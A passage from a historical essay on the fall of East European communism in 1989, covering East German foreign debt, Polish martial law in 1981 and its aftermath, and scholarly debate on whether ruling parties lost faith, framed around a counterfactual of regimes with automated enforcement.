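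The draft for the Politburo proposed borrowing another 2 to 3 billion Valutamark from West Germany. It also suggested telling Bonn that closer economic cooperation could make the existing border superfluous before the end of the century. Somebody crossed out this passage by hand in the Politburo's working copy. Schürer told the Politburo that East Germany could get economic advantages for such ideas now, but would lose the initiative if protesters demanded them first. East Germany got nothing in return when the Wall opened nine days later.

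### A smaller debt than the Politburo feared

In 1999 the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, published a reconstruction of East Germany's accounts with the rest of the world. It put the net debt at 19.9 billion Deutschmarks (about 10.8 billion dollars) at the end of 1989, about two-fifths of Schürer's 49 billion Deutschmarks. Süß's net figure of about 14 billion dollars lies between the two.

Part of the difference arises because a net figure subtracts what a country owns abroad, and East Germany had large deposits in Western banks. Schalck, one of the report's five authors, should have known that the position was better than it looked, because his department handled much of this business. If exports to the West were about 12 billion Valutamark a year, as the report implies, the Bundesbank's figure equals a little over a year and a half of exports instead of four years. The estimated cut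 in living standards was probably also too high, because part of it came from interest on the larger debt. East Germany was still spending more hard currency than it earned, but it was further from bankruptcy than its leaders believed.

Armin Volze, a specialist on East Germany's foreign debt, similarly places the acute danger of insolvency in 1981 and 1982. In a summary in histat's *List of authors*, part of a database of historical statistics, he writes that the government afterwards did whatever was necessary to remain able to pay. He finds that an acute inability to pay neither triggered nor accompanied the upheaval of 1989.

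The Politburo, however, acted on the figures it had. Schürer's report came three weeks after the Leipzig march, so it cannot explain the regime's retreat there, though the few leaders who had heard his warning in May already knew the trend. The report is more relevant to November, when Krenz had to decide whether to keep making concessions.

### Six countries compared

The debts of the six countries differed widely. The table gives rounded Western estimates of gross debt for Poland, Hungary, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Gross debt is everything a country owes in hard currency, without subtracting its deposits abroad. East Germany appears twice because its debt depends so much on the definition used.

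| Country | Hard-currency debt in 1989 (billion dollars) | Definition | Dollars per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | about 40 | gross, Western estimate | about 1,050 |
| Hungary | about 20 | gross, Western estimate | about 1,900 |
| East Germany | about 27 | Schürer and colleagues, converted from 49 billion Valutamark | about 1,600 |
| East Germany | 10.8 | net, Bundesbank | about 650 |
| Bulgaria | about 10 | gross, Western estimate | about 1,100 |
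| Czechoslovakia | about 8 | gross, Western estimate | about 500 |
| Romania | close to zero | after repayment | close to zero |

Debt was not a necessary condition for collapse, since the regimes in Czechoslovakia and Romania fell with little of it. Czechoslovakia owed little for an industrial country of more than 15 million people, and its regime gave way within two weeks of the first beating in Prague. The regime still had reason to worry about Western reactions, since Adamec warned of a boycott, but creditors had little leverage over it.

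Romania's debt rose from 1.2 billion dollars in 1971 to about 13 billion in 1982. When oil prices and interest rates went up, it had to turn to the International Monetary Fund, which attached economic conditions to its loans. Ceaușescu resented the conditions and decided to repay the entire debt. His government cut imports and exported food and fuel that Romanians needed at home. He had repaid the debt by the spring of 1989 but did not relax the austerity, and he was overthrown in December.

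Debt may have influenced when and how the regimes fell. Poland and Hungary owed the most and negotiated first, while Czechoslovakia and Romania owed the least and held out longest. With only six countries, this could easily be a coincidence, and Poland and Hungary also had stronger oppositions or more reformers in the party. But a government that needs foreign loans has more reason to seek a settlement than one that doesn't.

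Creditors could reward a particular decision, as West Germany did with Hungary. Hungary let East German refugees leave for Austria in September 1989 after a secret agreement with West Germany, which gave it a credit of 500 million Deutschmarks in return, according to Hertle, and promised to cover losses from any East German retaliation. Hungary's reformers had other reasons to open the border, but the credit made it easier to offend East Germany, their ally.

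### Broken promises

Bartel (2022), in *The Triumph of Broken Promises*, asks why the economic shocks of the 1970s brought down only communist governments when they had also hurt capitalist ones. Both kinds of government had promised security and rising living standards, and both came under pressure to break those promises. Western politicians could defend austerity with neoliberalism, the belief that markets should decide more and the state less, but communist leaders had no such defence, and Bartel argues that austerity destroyed their legitimacy. In an interview with Scepanovic and Laczó (2022), *Democracies Proved More Successful at Breaking Promises*, he argues that democracies were better at breaking their promises.

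Bartel told Robles (2024) that he began his project when he learned that the Eastern bloc owed the West 90 billion dollars. In East Germany, Krenz told a few Politburo colleagues in May 1989 that the policy of social benefits had to continue because "this is after all socialism in the GDR". His words fit Bartel's argument, since a party that defines socialism by the benefits it provides cannot easily justify cutting them.

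Bartel's account also suggests why some communists gave up power willingly. *How to Break a Promise*, a review in the CEU Review of Books, describes an idea that circulated in Poland before martial law, that if the party let the Catholic Church and the trade unions take part in decisions, they would share responsibility for the hardship that followed. The reviewer finds that such power-sharing became the usual way of justifying austerity in Eastern Europe in 1989, but criticises Bartel for giving too much weight to Western social goods in explaining why austerity succeeded in the United States and Britain and failed in Poland.

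In Bartel's account, austerity is dangerous to a government because people will not consent to it. Force, automated or not, is another way to make them put up with it. In Romania, the closest real example, Ceaușescu imposed extreme austerity for about seven years with human enforcers and without sharing power. His fall supports Bartel's claim that austerity ruined communist legitimacy, but the time he lasted also shows that a government can survive for years after losing its legitimacy.

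The historian Stephen Kotkin compares East European communism to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones and collapses when no new money comes in. East Germany's 1989 accounts look much like this, with new loans repaying old ones. But unlike a Ponzi scheme, a state has other income from factories, farms and taxpayers, and it can refuse to pay its creditors and carry on. Romania had stopped relying on new loans years before its government fell.

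Kotkin and his co-author Jan Gross use a second comparison that fits Romania better. According to The Nation's *Empire Falls* (2009), they liken the revolutions in East Germany and Romania to bank runs, because masses of people withdrew their acquiescence once the government wavered. Such a run can start in a country with no foreign debt.

### What a massacre would have cost

Hertle argues that violent repression would have ruled out a new West German loan, the SED's last resort. The credit stop of 1982 supports his argument, since a crackdown in another country helped cause it. A massacre in Leipzig would probably have had a stronger effect on lenders.

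East Germany also received large sums from West Germany for political reasons rather than as commercial credit. Volze calculates that these payments were worth between 12 and 50 percent of East Germany's hard-currency export earnings. In 1988 Bonn agreed to raise the largest of them, the annual transit payment, from 525 million to 860 million Deutschmarks from 1990. A crackdown would not have stopped all of this money, because West Berlin would still have depended on the transit routes Bonn was paying for.

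Refraining from force did not bring the loans either. On 1 November Gorbachev told Krenz that the Soviet Union could not help. Five days later Schalck was in Bonn, seeking loans totalling 12 to 13 billion Deutschmarks. His most urgent request was for 3.8 billion to give travellers Western money under the planned travel law. Rudolf Seiters, the head of Chancellor Kohl's office, answered on 7 November that the SED would first have to give up its monopoly on power, allow independent parties and guarantee free elections.

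A regime that accepted these terms would not count as saved, so Bonn's offer left the SED to choose between giving up power in return for money and trying to keep power without it. This weakens the financial argument against force, because the loans that a crackdown would have ruled out were available only if the SED gave up its dictatorship.

Krenz and his colleagues did not see the choice so clearly before 7 November, and their hopes for better terms affected policy. On the morning of 7 November most of the Politburo still opposed putting the whole travel law into effect at once, partly because talks with Bonn were going on. The shortage of hard currency had also weakened the draft law published on 6 November, which let travellers exchange their own money for only 15 Deutschmarks a year. Demonstrators chanted "Around the world in thirty days, without money".

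The pressure extended beyond East Germany. *How Capitalism Underwrote Its Own Stability in the Cold War*, a review of Bartel's book in the magazine *Damage*, describes how Western lenders attached political and economic conditions to new loans while Moscow reduced its aid. Poland and Hungary would have had more to lose from a crackdown than Czechoslovakia or Romania, because they had more loans to renew.

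### Governing after default

A state is insolvent when it cannot pay its foreign creditors on time. A court can put an insolvent company under an administrator, but it cannot do this to a government with an army. The Polish government had to ask its creditors for more time in 1981, and the party ruled for another eight years. Insolvency threatens a ruling party indirectly. Without credit the country imports less, factories run short of parts and shops of goods, and the population or the party's own officials may then turn against the leaders.

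Schürer and colleagues feared that insolvency would lead to a rescheduling in which the IMF would dictate policy, demanding privatisation, an end to subsidies and less state control of the economy. If the SED had just fired on its citizens, it could have refused these terms and accepted that it would receive no new money.

They expected imports from the West to exceed exports by 6 billion Valutamark from 1986 to 1990, or a little over 1 billion a year. Exports were about 12 billion a year. East Germany therefore needed most of its new loans to service old ones. If it had stopped paying its creditors completely, and had still been able to trade for cash, it would have had to cut its Western imports by only a tenth, roughly estimated from these figures.

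In practice the cut would have been deeper. Creditors might have seized East German money and goods abroad, and suppliers would have wanted payment in advance. Western governments might have added sanctions after a massacre, and customers could have gone elsewhere. But even a complete stop would have taken time to do damage. Western imports cost roughly a billion Valutamark a month, so 3 billion in deposits, the amount Bonn's help had brought in a few years earlier, would have paid for about three months of imports if Western banks had not frozen the accounts first.

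Lack of money was therefore very unlikely to bring down East Germany or any of the other regimes between a crackdown in October and the first test date, 1 January 1990. Over the five years to 1 January 1995, it was a much greater danger. Ceaușescu's seven years of austerity show that a communist government could last that long in severe hardship, but he had advantages that the SED lacked. Romania produced its own oil and food, and it had no rich neighbour that spoke the same language, broadcast into Romanian homes and gave citizenship to any Romanian who arrived.

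East Germany would have depended on Soviet fuel throughout those years, and it would also have had to keep its workers from leaving. By the end of October 1989, 188,180 people had applied to emigrate, and a fall in living standards on the scale Schürer described would have given many more workers a reason to go.

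## What did martial law in Poland achieve, and what did it fail to achieve?

On the night of 12–13 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's communist party leader, prime minister and defence minister, imposed martial law to break up Solidarity, a union with about ten million members. His government could not pay its debts, but almost everyone who received his orders carried them out, so this is the nearest real case to a regime with automated enforcement. The party kept its monopoly on power for more than seven years, until Jaruzelski negotiated it away with people he had jailed.

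### The night of 12–13 December

The government had prepared the operation for more than a year. *On the Decision to Introduce Martial Law in Poland in 1981* (Paczkowski and Werblan, 1997) contains two historians' reports to a parliamentary commission, and in his, Paczkowski traces the first steps to August 1980, before the government had agreed to let Solidarity exist. By the end of 1980 the interior ministry had a list of 12,900 people to detain, about half of them for political reasons. Soldiers and police officials tested the plans in a joint exercise in February 1981, and by mid-September they could start the operation within 48 hours of a political decision.

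The police received the signal to act about nine hours before the Council of State, which had the legal power to declare martial law, met to approve it. They were already arresting people when the Council met. Paczkowski calls this a "legal coup d'etat".

Mierzejewska and Pietraszek, in *Wprowadzenie stanu wojennego i akcja Jodła* ("The Introduction of Martial Law and Operation Fir"), count 70,000 soldiers, 30,000 policemen, more than 10,000 secret police officers, 1,396 tanks and nearly 2,000 armoured carriers in the operation. Kozłowski (2023) gives 80,000 soldiers and over 60,000 police and secret police. The lower figure for soldiers seems to cover the first hours and the higher one the rest of December. By either count, the operation used at least 12 times as many men as the East German authorities sent to Leipzig in October 1989, though it covered a whole country.

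The authorities cut off every telephone in the country, including those of hospitals and fire stations, according to Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN, 2006). They closed the borders, imposed a night curfew and required permits for travel. On the first night they detained more than 3,000 people, including nearly all of Solidarity's national leadership. They eventually interned 9,736 people without trial, though never more than 5,128 at one time.

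Workers went on strike in more than 200 workplaces, and the police broke 40 of these strikes by force, according to Chwastek, Duber and Miwa-Młot in *Martial Law 1981-1983*. A Solidarity leader whom Kozłowski quotes said that tanks usually rammed the gates or walls at night, riot police followed with batons and gas, and officers picked out the people on their lists. At the Wujek coal mine in Katowice on 16 December, a special riot police unit opened fire. Six miners died of their wounds that day and three more later, according to Przystanek Historia's *The world is watching*. The news frightened workers elsewhere into giving up. The last strikers, 1,200 men underground in the Piast mine, came up on 28 December.

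### Why the men obeyed

Jaruzelski arranged the operation so that the men least likely to attack workers did not have to. The government had used regular soldiers against workers on the Baltic coast in December 1970, and the army's leaders did not want to repeat this. *The Polish Military After Martial Law* (Johnson and Kliszewski, 1983) reports on a conference of Western specialists held ten months into martial law. The specialists said the government had strengthened the ZOMO, the riot police, more than Western observers realised, and described its members as a mixture of political loyalists, alienated young men and former criminals.

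Soldiers guarded buildings, manned checkpoints and drove the tanks, which frightened people and opened the way for the police. One conscript later recalled trying not to look at anybody and pretending to come from another town. He was ashamed, but his commanders only needed him to be there. A speaker at the 1982 conference said the army had "not really been tested", and the participants doubted that it could take over if the riot police failed.

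The army's leaders had also taken steps beforehand to keep conscripts reliable. The CIA's *Measures Taken to Ensure the Reliability of Polish Conscripts* (1982) relays a former Polish General Staff officer's account of two plans. Under one, from the spring of 1981, units that were to act against Solidarity in their own area received new recruits from other provinces. The other put recruits in separate companies, where they could not pass on Solidarity's ideas to older soldiers, but the officer did not know how widely commanders applied it.

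The army normally replaced a quarter of its conscripts every six months. In October 1981, in the most important step, the ground forces kept the men who were due to go home and postponed the new intake. The men they kept had been in uniform since October 1979, before Solidarity existed, while many of the young men waiting to be drafted had sworn in church never to use weapons against workers. The army accepted that separate companies of recruits were less fit for combat and disrupted training.

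Poles were also poorly placed to resist the order. Władysław Frasyniuk, one of Solidarity's leaders, later said that nobody had expected such a weak-looking government to send soldiers and policemen against them, and that they had been more afraid of a Soviet invasion. In surveys cited by the IPN, support for Solidarity fell from 74 percent in September 1981 to 58 percent in late November, while confidence in the government rose from 30 to 51 percent. In January 1982, 51 percent of a sample in Warsaw called martial law justified or rather justified. Respondents under martial law had reason to give a safe answer, but the earlier figures come from a time when Poles spoke unusually freely.

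Obedience in December 1981 therefore depended on what the government asked its men to do, and against whom. A secret Polish analysis in Polish History's *December 1980 the Soviet invasion of Poland* predicted that if Soviet troops invaded, some Polish units would probably disobey their commanders and fight back. Machines would have obeyed both under martial law and in an invasion. But Jaruzelski got nearly all the obedience he needed from people through a year of planning, so machines might have made that year unnecessary but could have improved the operation itself only slightly.

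### An operation without a Soviet reserve

Jaruzelski did not know in advance that his men would succeed. In late November the interior ministry described a worst case in which workers occupied factories across the country, crowds attacked party buildings, and the government might need help from Warsaw Pact forces. He later defended martial law as the lesser evil because he believed the alternative was a Soviet invasion.

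Soviet records from that month contradict part of this defence. Kramer (1999), in *Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981*, translates the transcript of a Politburo meeting on 10 December. Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, said the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Poland fell under Solidarity's control. He was worried about Western sanctions and said Soviet leaders had to think of their own country first. Nobody at the meeting argued for an invasion.

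Kramer cautions that this policy had limits. Andropov also wanted to protect the supply lines that ran through Poland to the Soviet army in East Germany, and the defence minister said he was reinforcing the Soviet garrisons in Poland. Kramer finds it hard to believe that Moscow would have stood by if martial law had collapsed into widespread violence. The transcript records what Soviet leaders intended before they knew the outcome, and a Polish civil war might have changed their minds.

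There is a separate dispute over whether Jaruzelski wanted to keep Soviet troops out or bring them in. In 1992 Anatoly Gribkov, a former chief of staff of the Warsaw Pact, said that Jaruzelski had repeatedly asked for a promise of military help and that Moscow had refused. Jaruzelski denied this. Byrne's *New Evidence on the Polish Crisis 1980-1982* describes a conference near Warsaw in November 1997 at which the two sides met. Viktor Anoshkin, a former adjutant to the Warsaw Pact's commander, Marshal Kulikov, let participants copy pages from his December 1981 notebook.

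According to those pages, Jaruzelski asked Moscow on 11 December whether he could count on additional Soviet troops. When the answer was no, he said, "This is terrible news for us!!" His chief of staff suggested postponing the operation by a day. Kulikov replied that the Poles had enough strength and should act. Kramer concludes in an article in the same collection that Jaruzelski was seeking the intervention he later claimed to have prevented.

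At the conference Jaruzelski confronted Kulikov and accused him of denying what he had once told Jaruzelski. The National Security Archive, which helped organise the meeting, still calls the question of Jaruzelski's motives unresolved. The notebook is strong evidence about the last few days before martial law, because Anoshkin wrote it at the time and Jaruzelski's friend General Kiszczak confirmed that Jaruzelski had phoned Moscow to ask about help. It is weaker evidence about the previous sixteen months, when Soviet divisions were exercising on Poland's borders and Polish leaders could not know what the Soviet Politburo was saying. Jaruzelski may have feared an invasion for much of 1981 and still have wanted Soviet troops behind him in December. According to The Moscow Times' *Principals Rehash Polish Cold War*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, formerly President Carter's national security adviser,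 thought after seeing the documents that Jaruzelski could have told Moscow that Poland's government was Poland's own business.

Jaruzelski imposed martial law after Moscow had refused to rescue him, so the loss of the Soviet guarantee was not enough on its own to stop a communist leader from using force. But he knew that Moscow wanted the crackdown, and he hoped the Soviets would help pay for it. In October 1989 Honecker could count on neither Soviet approval nor Soviet money. Jaruzelski acted without obedient machines, though they would have given him the reserve he was begging for, and he might then have acted earlier and with more confidence.

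### What force did for the economy

Martial law ended the strikes, but output fell by 5.5 percent in 1982 and prices doubled, according to official figures that the IPN cites. In February 1982 the government raised food prices by up to 250 percent. Price rises had set off strikes or riots in 1970, 1976 and 1980, and each time the party had retreated or made large concessions. This time soldiers were in the streets, and the increases held. Real wages fell by about a quarter in a single year, according to official statistics.

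That is close to the cut that Schürer thought would make East Germany "ungovernable", but Poland remained governable. Force can therefore impose a sudden drop in living standards, at least once, on a population that has just lost its leaders.

Coercion also helped raise coal output, from about 163 million tonnes in 1981 to 189 million in 1982. The government had put the mines and many other important workplaces under military rules, with severe penalties for absence as well as for protest. It also brought back Saturday shifts, for which it paid extra. Such methods work better in mining than in most work because a commissar can count the miners and weigh the coal. He cannot easily tell whether a fitter has repaired a machine properly or whether a designer has tried to produce something a foreign customer would want.

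Many factories also lacked the Western parts and materials they had come to depend on, because Poland could no longer buy them on credit. A worker who arrived on time could still find his machine idle. After 1982 Poland exported more to the West than it imported, but largely by cutting imports, which held back the industries that should have been producing exports.

Private farmers, who owned about three-quarters of the farmland, posed a different problem. Nikolai Baibakov, the Soviet planning chief, returned from Warsaw in December 1981 and told his colleagues that the farmers were withholding grain and meat from the state while private markets were well supplied at high prices. He suggested requisitioning, according to Kramer's transcript. On the first day of martial law, Jaruzelski told the Polish Politburo that farmers must sell to the state and should be warned of the consequences if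 they did not, but that he did not want compulsory deliveries. Armed men or machines could have seized the food that winter, but the farmers would then have had little reason to grow a surplus the following year.

Jaruzelski expected Moscow to cover part of the gap. His government had asked the Soviet Union and its allies for about $1.5 billion in additional supplies for the first three months of 1982, including oil, grain, iron ore and fertiliser. Baibakov warned that the Soviet Union could provide them only by drawing on state reserves or cutting supplies to its own shops. Brezhnev still promised economic help when he phoned Jaruzelski on 13 December to congratulate him.

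Western governments responded with sanctions. The United States imposed the first on 23 December 1981. In October 1982, after the Polish parliament had dissolved Solidarity, the United States withdrew normal tariff treatment for Polish goods. It also blocked Poland's entry into the International Monetary Fund. Western governments stopped negotiating about the debts Poland owed them and did not sign a new rescheduling agreement until 1985. Poland paid them very little in the meantime. Commercial banks began rescheduling their own loans earlier, in 1982. But much of the interest went unpaid and became new debt. The unpaid interest and the fall of the dollar after 1985 raised Poland's debt from about 25 billion dollars in 1981 to about 39 billion in 1987.

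The United States lifted its sanctions in stages, and each stage depended on the release of prisoners. Washington dropped its objection to Poland's IMF membership in December 1984, a few months after a large amnesty. It lifted the last sanctions in February 1987, after the Polish government had freed almost all remaining political prisoners the previous September. Jaruzelski had to undo part of what martial law had accomplished to regain access to Western money.

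The economy grew again from 1983, but by 1988 national income was only back to about its 1978 level, while the population had grown by nearly three million. In 1987 real wages were still about a fifth lower than in 1981. Poland also lost many workers. By August 1982 employers had dismissed more than 55,000 people for political reasons or for protesting, and Kozłowski reports estimates that up to a million Poles left for good during the 1980s. The authorities gradually opened the borders and pushed some opponents to leave. Jaruzelski told Soviet officials that he had in mind the example of Fidel Castro, who had let thousands of Cubans leave in 1980.

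### Solidarity underground

The few Solidarity leaders who had escaped arrest set up an underground leadership in April 1982. It included Frasyniuk, until the police caught him that October, and Zbigniew Bujak, who stayed in hiding for more than four years. On 31 August 1982, the union's second anniversary, people demonstrated in many cities. But few workers responded when the underground leaders called for strikes that November, and most Poles concentrated on getting by. Activists printed newspapers and books, broadcast on a secret radio station and collected money abroad. Kozłowski puts the CIA's support at about 20 million dollars.

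The surviving organisation was much too small to threaten the government, but because of it, workers who went on strike could still call for Solidarity by name and had leaders they recognised. Automated surveillance might have found Bujak within weeks, and this is probably where better equipment could have helped Jaruzelski most. But his government did catch Bujak in May 1986, then released him in September with the other political prisoners because by then it needed better relations with the West more than it needed to keep him in prison.

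The party never recovered. It had been losing members since 1980, and martial law drove out more, both those who objected to the use of force and those the leadership considered too sympathetic to Solidarity. A military council publicly took power, while Jaruzelski and six colleagues made the real decisions. *The USSR's Stance on the Introduction of Martial Law in Poland* (2023) notes that Moscow criticised how the party had lost power to the army and police.

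### The referendum and the strikes of 1988

By 1987 the government wanted to raise prices sharply again as part of an economic reform. This time it held a referendum first, on 29 November. It asked voters whether they supported a radical programme of economic recovery, which would mean two or three difficult years, and whether they wanted a more democratic political life. Each proposal needed a yes from half of all eligible voters. About two-thirds of those who voted said yes to each, but a third of the electorate stayed at home, so the proposals received the support of only 44 and 46 percent of eligible voters, and the government announced that it had lost.

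In February 1988 the government raised food prices by about 40 percent anyway. Workers demanded higher pay to make up for it, and managers often gave in to keep production going. Wages rose with prices, so the reform lost much of its purpose. In late April the Lenin steelworks at Nowa Huta, near Kraków, went on strike, followed by the Gdańsk shipyard. Riot police obeyed orders, as in 1981, and stormed the steelworks before dawn on 5 May, ending the strike there. The shipyard workers gave up five days later without an agreement.

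Three months later new strikes began, first on 15 August at the July Manifesto mine in Silesia, where riot police had used firearms in December 1981. They spread to other mines, the port of Szczecin and, again, the Gdańsk shipyard. Many of the strikers were too young to have belonged to the original Solidarity, but they demanded its return. Far fewer people took part than in 1980. The leadership considered a state of emergency, and its police could probably have broken these strikes too.

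Instead, on 26 August Interior Minister Czesław Kiszczak went on television to offer talks. Five days later he met Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's chairman, whom he had interned in 1981. Wałęsa persuaded the strikers to go back to work. Many party officials still refused to make the union legal again, so at a Central Committee meeting in January 1989 Jaruzelski, Kiszczak, Defence Minister Florian Siwicki and Prime Minister Mieczysław Rakowski threatened to resign unless the committee agreed. All four had belonged to the group of seven that ran martial law.

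The Round Table talks lasted from 6 February to 5 April. The government agreed to legalise Solidarity and hold an election in June. The party and its allies would keep 65 percent of the seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, and anyone could compete for the rest and for all 100 seats in a new Senate. The two houses would elect a president with substantial powers, and both sides expected this to be Jaruzelski. The party's leaders thought they would still control the system after bringing the opposition into it, and that the opposition would share the blame for painful reforms. Solidarity then won every Sejm seat open to it and 99 seats in the Senate.

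The Polish historian Włodzimierz Borodziej finds that the leadership had learned the limits of force from experience. In December 1970 soldiers and police shot dead more than 40 people on the Baltic coast after a rise in food prices. They had obeyed their orders, yet the party leader, Władysław Gomułka, lost his post within days, and new strikes forced his successor to cancel the price rise two months later. In 1981 the generals used force far more skilfully and killed fewer people, but by 1988 they again had strikes, rising prices and a debt they could not pay. Jaruzelski and Kiszczak, who knew better than anyone else in the party what another crackdown could achieve, pressed for talks.

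### Did martial law succeed after all?

One can also read the same events as a success for force. Jaruzelski broke the largest opposition movement in the bloc in about two weeks, with fairly few deaths, and his party ruled for more than seven more years. Kramer argues that the change by 1989 was in Soviet policy rather than in the strength of the opposition. If so, martial law might have kept working for as long as Moscow supported it.

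A regime that cracked down in October 1989 would have needed to survive just over five years to reach the second test date, 1 January 1995. The Polish party lasted considerably longer than that after December 1981, despite a stagnant economy, unpaid debts and a population that mostly disliked it. Economic failure alone therefore does not show that a regime that cracked down in 1989 would have collapsed before 1995.

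The order of events in 1988 and 1989 suggests that Moscow's change of course was not the only reason martial law failed. Kiszczak offered talks in August 1988, and the Central Committee accepted Solidarity's return in January 1989. The Soviet Politburo did not decide against intervention until March, and it did so in secret. Gorbachev had already begun to condemn the use of force abroad, and he approved of the Polish talks, but nobody in Warsaw could be sure what he would do if the party lost power. The Polish leaders chose to negotiate while the police still obeyed them and they still had some reason to hope for Soviet protection.

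The change in Moscow was still necessary for communist rule to end as it did. In 1981 Soviet leaders had treated compromise with Solidarity as surrender, and they helped to remove Jaruzelski's predecessor, Stanisław Kania, because he would not crush the union. If leaders with the same views had been in power in 1988, they would probably have demanded another crackdown, and Jaruzelski would probably have carried it out. Gorbachev allowed Jaruzelski to look for another solution, and Jaruzelski's failure to revive the economy gave him a reason to want one. Kozłowski accurately concludes that martial law only gained the government time, though seven years was a substantial gain.

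A regime that imitated Jaruzelski in October 1989 would have lacked several of his advantages. He struck first, in winter, and could arrest the opposition's leaders in one night, whereas the crowds in Leipzig had no such leadership. Every neighbouring state was communist and wanted him to succeed. Many Poles believed that the Soviets would invade if martial law failed, although Moscow had privately ruled out doing so. Automated enforcement could have offset some of these disadvantages by keeping large forces on the streets for months without them tiring or being swayed by protesters. It would not have supplied the grain, oil and iron ore that Jaruzelski requested from Moscow along with troops.

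## Had the ruling parties stopped believing in their right to rule?

The Polish generals offered to negotiate in 1988 while their police still obeyed them. Several scholars think that by then communist officials across Eastern Europe no longer believed they had a right to govern. Automated enforcement would have removed the need for police who believed in the regime, but it would have gone unused if nobody at the top still wanted to order it.

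### An establishment without confidence

In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Kotkin and Gross argue that the communist establishment brought down its own system. By "uncivil society" they mean the party officials, secret policemen, army officers and most privileged intellectuals, who with their families made up about 5 to 7 percent of the population. These people had studied together, and they controlled all state property. Outside Poland, the organised opposition was tiny by comparison. At the beginning of 1989, the Czechoslovak security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents. Kotkin and Gross think so few people could not have destroyed the system.

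In a 2009 interview for Princeton University's *Perspective on*, Kotkin said that Romania had fewer than a thousand communists when the regime began in the 1940s, but they were sure that history was on their side and were willing to kill for their cause. Their successors in the 1980s controlled everything but had lost that certainty. Communism had promised a better life than capitalism, and the growing gap with the West demoralised them, as did their dependence on Western loans. When crowds challenged these officials, Kotkin says, they were not ready "to go to the wall" for their system.

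Kotkin and Gross also describe an establishment that had become incompetent. Officials protected their own jobs by promoting less able people, who did the same. Subordinates gave their superiors false good news. The party denied that social conflict existed, so it had no ordinary way to settle it, and even a student meeting about a banned play could turn into a crisis.

Besides demoralisation, Kotkin lists the crowds and Gorbachev's withdrawal of the Soviet guarantee as causes. In a passage from the book, reproduced in *1989* (2023) on the blog Far Outliers, he says that where the establishment was determined to hold on, mass demonstrations had to give it a "shove". Automated enforcement could have resisted those demonstrations, but it would have been useless to leaders who had already decided to leave.

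Garton Ash, in The New York Review of Books, objects that Kotkin gives the opposition almost no role. Kotkin and Gross write that neither dissidents nor Civic Forum, the Czechoslovak opposition movement, led the general strike of November 1989. Garton Ash replies that someone had to call the strike, and that real organisations can form within days around a handful of known dissidents. He is right about Prague, but his point explains how the regime came under pressure and leaves open why its leaders then gave way so quickly.

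### Rulers who needed a theory

*Legitimation from the Top to Civil Society* (Di Palma, 1991) explains why lost belief could be especially damaging to communist rulers. Most governments claim that the people have in some way approved them. Communist rulers based their right to rule on a theory of history in which the whole world was destined for communism and the party knew the way there. Di Palma calls this "legitimation from the top". It did not require popular consent, so an unpopular party could govern with a clear conscience. But once the theory became indefensible, the rulers had no other justification.

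Di Palma argues that the regimes lost confidence in their "mandate from heaven" when their Soviet patron stopped justifying them. If this is right, the change in Moscow partly caused the loss of belief. An East German official who had learned his doctrine from the Soviet party would have found it hard to keep believing it once that party began to question it.

*What Happened in Eastern Europe in 1989?*, by the sociologist Chirot (1990), puts more weight on moral disgust. Shortages forced almost everyone to break rules to get by, which left managers and professionals open to blackmail and feeling that they were living a lie. Petty officials copied the arbitrary behaviour of their superiors. Chirot thinks peasants might have put up with this, but communism had produced an educated urban population that compared the official ideals with daily life. Novelists and essayists spread the sense of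 corruption until it destroyed the rulers' will to resist.

### How do we know what they believed?

These accounts share a weakness, because officials' loss of faith cannot explain why they gave up power if giving up power is the main evidence for that loss.

Chirot's argument is nearly circular in this way. He observes that the regimes had loyal secret police, plenty of tanks and no foreign invader to fear, and that only Romania's army was thoroughly alienated. He finds the economic problems too mild to explain a revolution, and concludes that the cause must have been "utter moral rot". This argument by elimination works only if he has ruled out every other cause, but he also writes that the events of 1989 would not have happened without the Soviet crisis. He admits that scholars barely know how to study moral feeling, and relies mostly on literature, which shows what writers and their readers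 thought, though Politburo members may have thought differently.

Prediction is a better test of the theory, which wrongly suggested that China's communist party would fall. Chirot found it hard to believe that China would not follow Eastern Europe. The 1991 essay in ChinaFile noted that Beijing's hardliners had not appealed to communist doctrine in 1989, judged that the party had lost its purpose, and predicted that it would soon be gone. The party was still in power 35 years later. Officials can stop believing a doctrine and still want to keep the power it gave them. Deng's colleagues may have had little faith left in Marxism, but they had no doubt that the party should rule.

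The strongest evidence from before the autumn of 1989 comes from Hungary. Kotkin and Gross report that the official trade unions and the party's youth organisation began to shrink from 1985, and that Hungarians were spending a third of their working time in the private sector. Some party officials preferred to become business and property owners, and a larger number came to favour a multiparty system. The party accepted such a system in February 1989, a month after Poland's leaders made their party accept Solidarity. Leading communists in both countries were therefore giving up the party's monopoly before the collapse that their loss of belief is supposed to explain.

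The East German evidence is less clear. In *Communist Parties Revisited*, a collection of research on the ruling parties, Bergien and Gieseke report that the SED spent a growing share of its budget on staff while its spending on ideological work fell. By the party's own secret count, at least 40 percent of its members were state or party officials. Bergien and Gieseke think that only a minority of members in the bloc's parties believed in Marxism-Leninism in the strict sense, and that most judged the party by living standards and prospects. The SED's budgets show that it kept its officials loyal with salaries and careers, but not what the Politburo's members thought. Bergien and Gieseke consider the beliefs of higher officials an open question.

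Speeches are poor evidence of whether party leaders still believed in their right to rule. In January 1989 Honecker declared that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in fifty or a hundred years if the reasons for it remained. This suggests that his convictions were intact, but he could have been repeating a formula. The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, whom Di Palma quotes, wrote in 1983 that party functionaries repeated absurdities until they came to believe or "half-believe" them. A half-believer might sound exactly like Honecker, and his doubt might show only when he had to order a massacre.

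Ceaușescu is the clearest exception. Chirot thinks he held on to the Stalinist vision until his last day in power and still believed he had enough legitimacy to carry on. This belief explains why he gave the order to shoot, but it did not keep the army on his side.

### Losing faith or expecting to lose

An official may refuse to defend his party because he no longer thinks it deserves to rule, or because he thinks it deserves to rule but expects it to lose. The two refusals look the same from outside. Reliable machines could have persuaded the second kind of official that his side would win, but they would have made little difference to the first.

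Loyalty based on careers can also disappear without any change of belief. The political scientists Levitsky and Way summarise research finding that ruling parties keep ambitious people loyal by offering them the chance of a better post later. This works only while those people expect the party to survive. Once Moscow had withdrawn its protection and neighbouring parties had begun to fall, an East German district secretary had good reason to think that his career in the SED was over.

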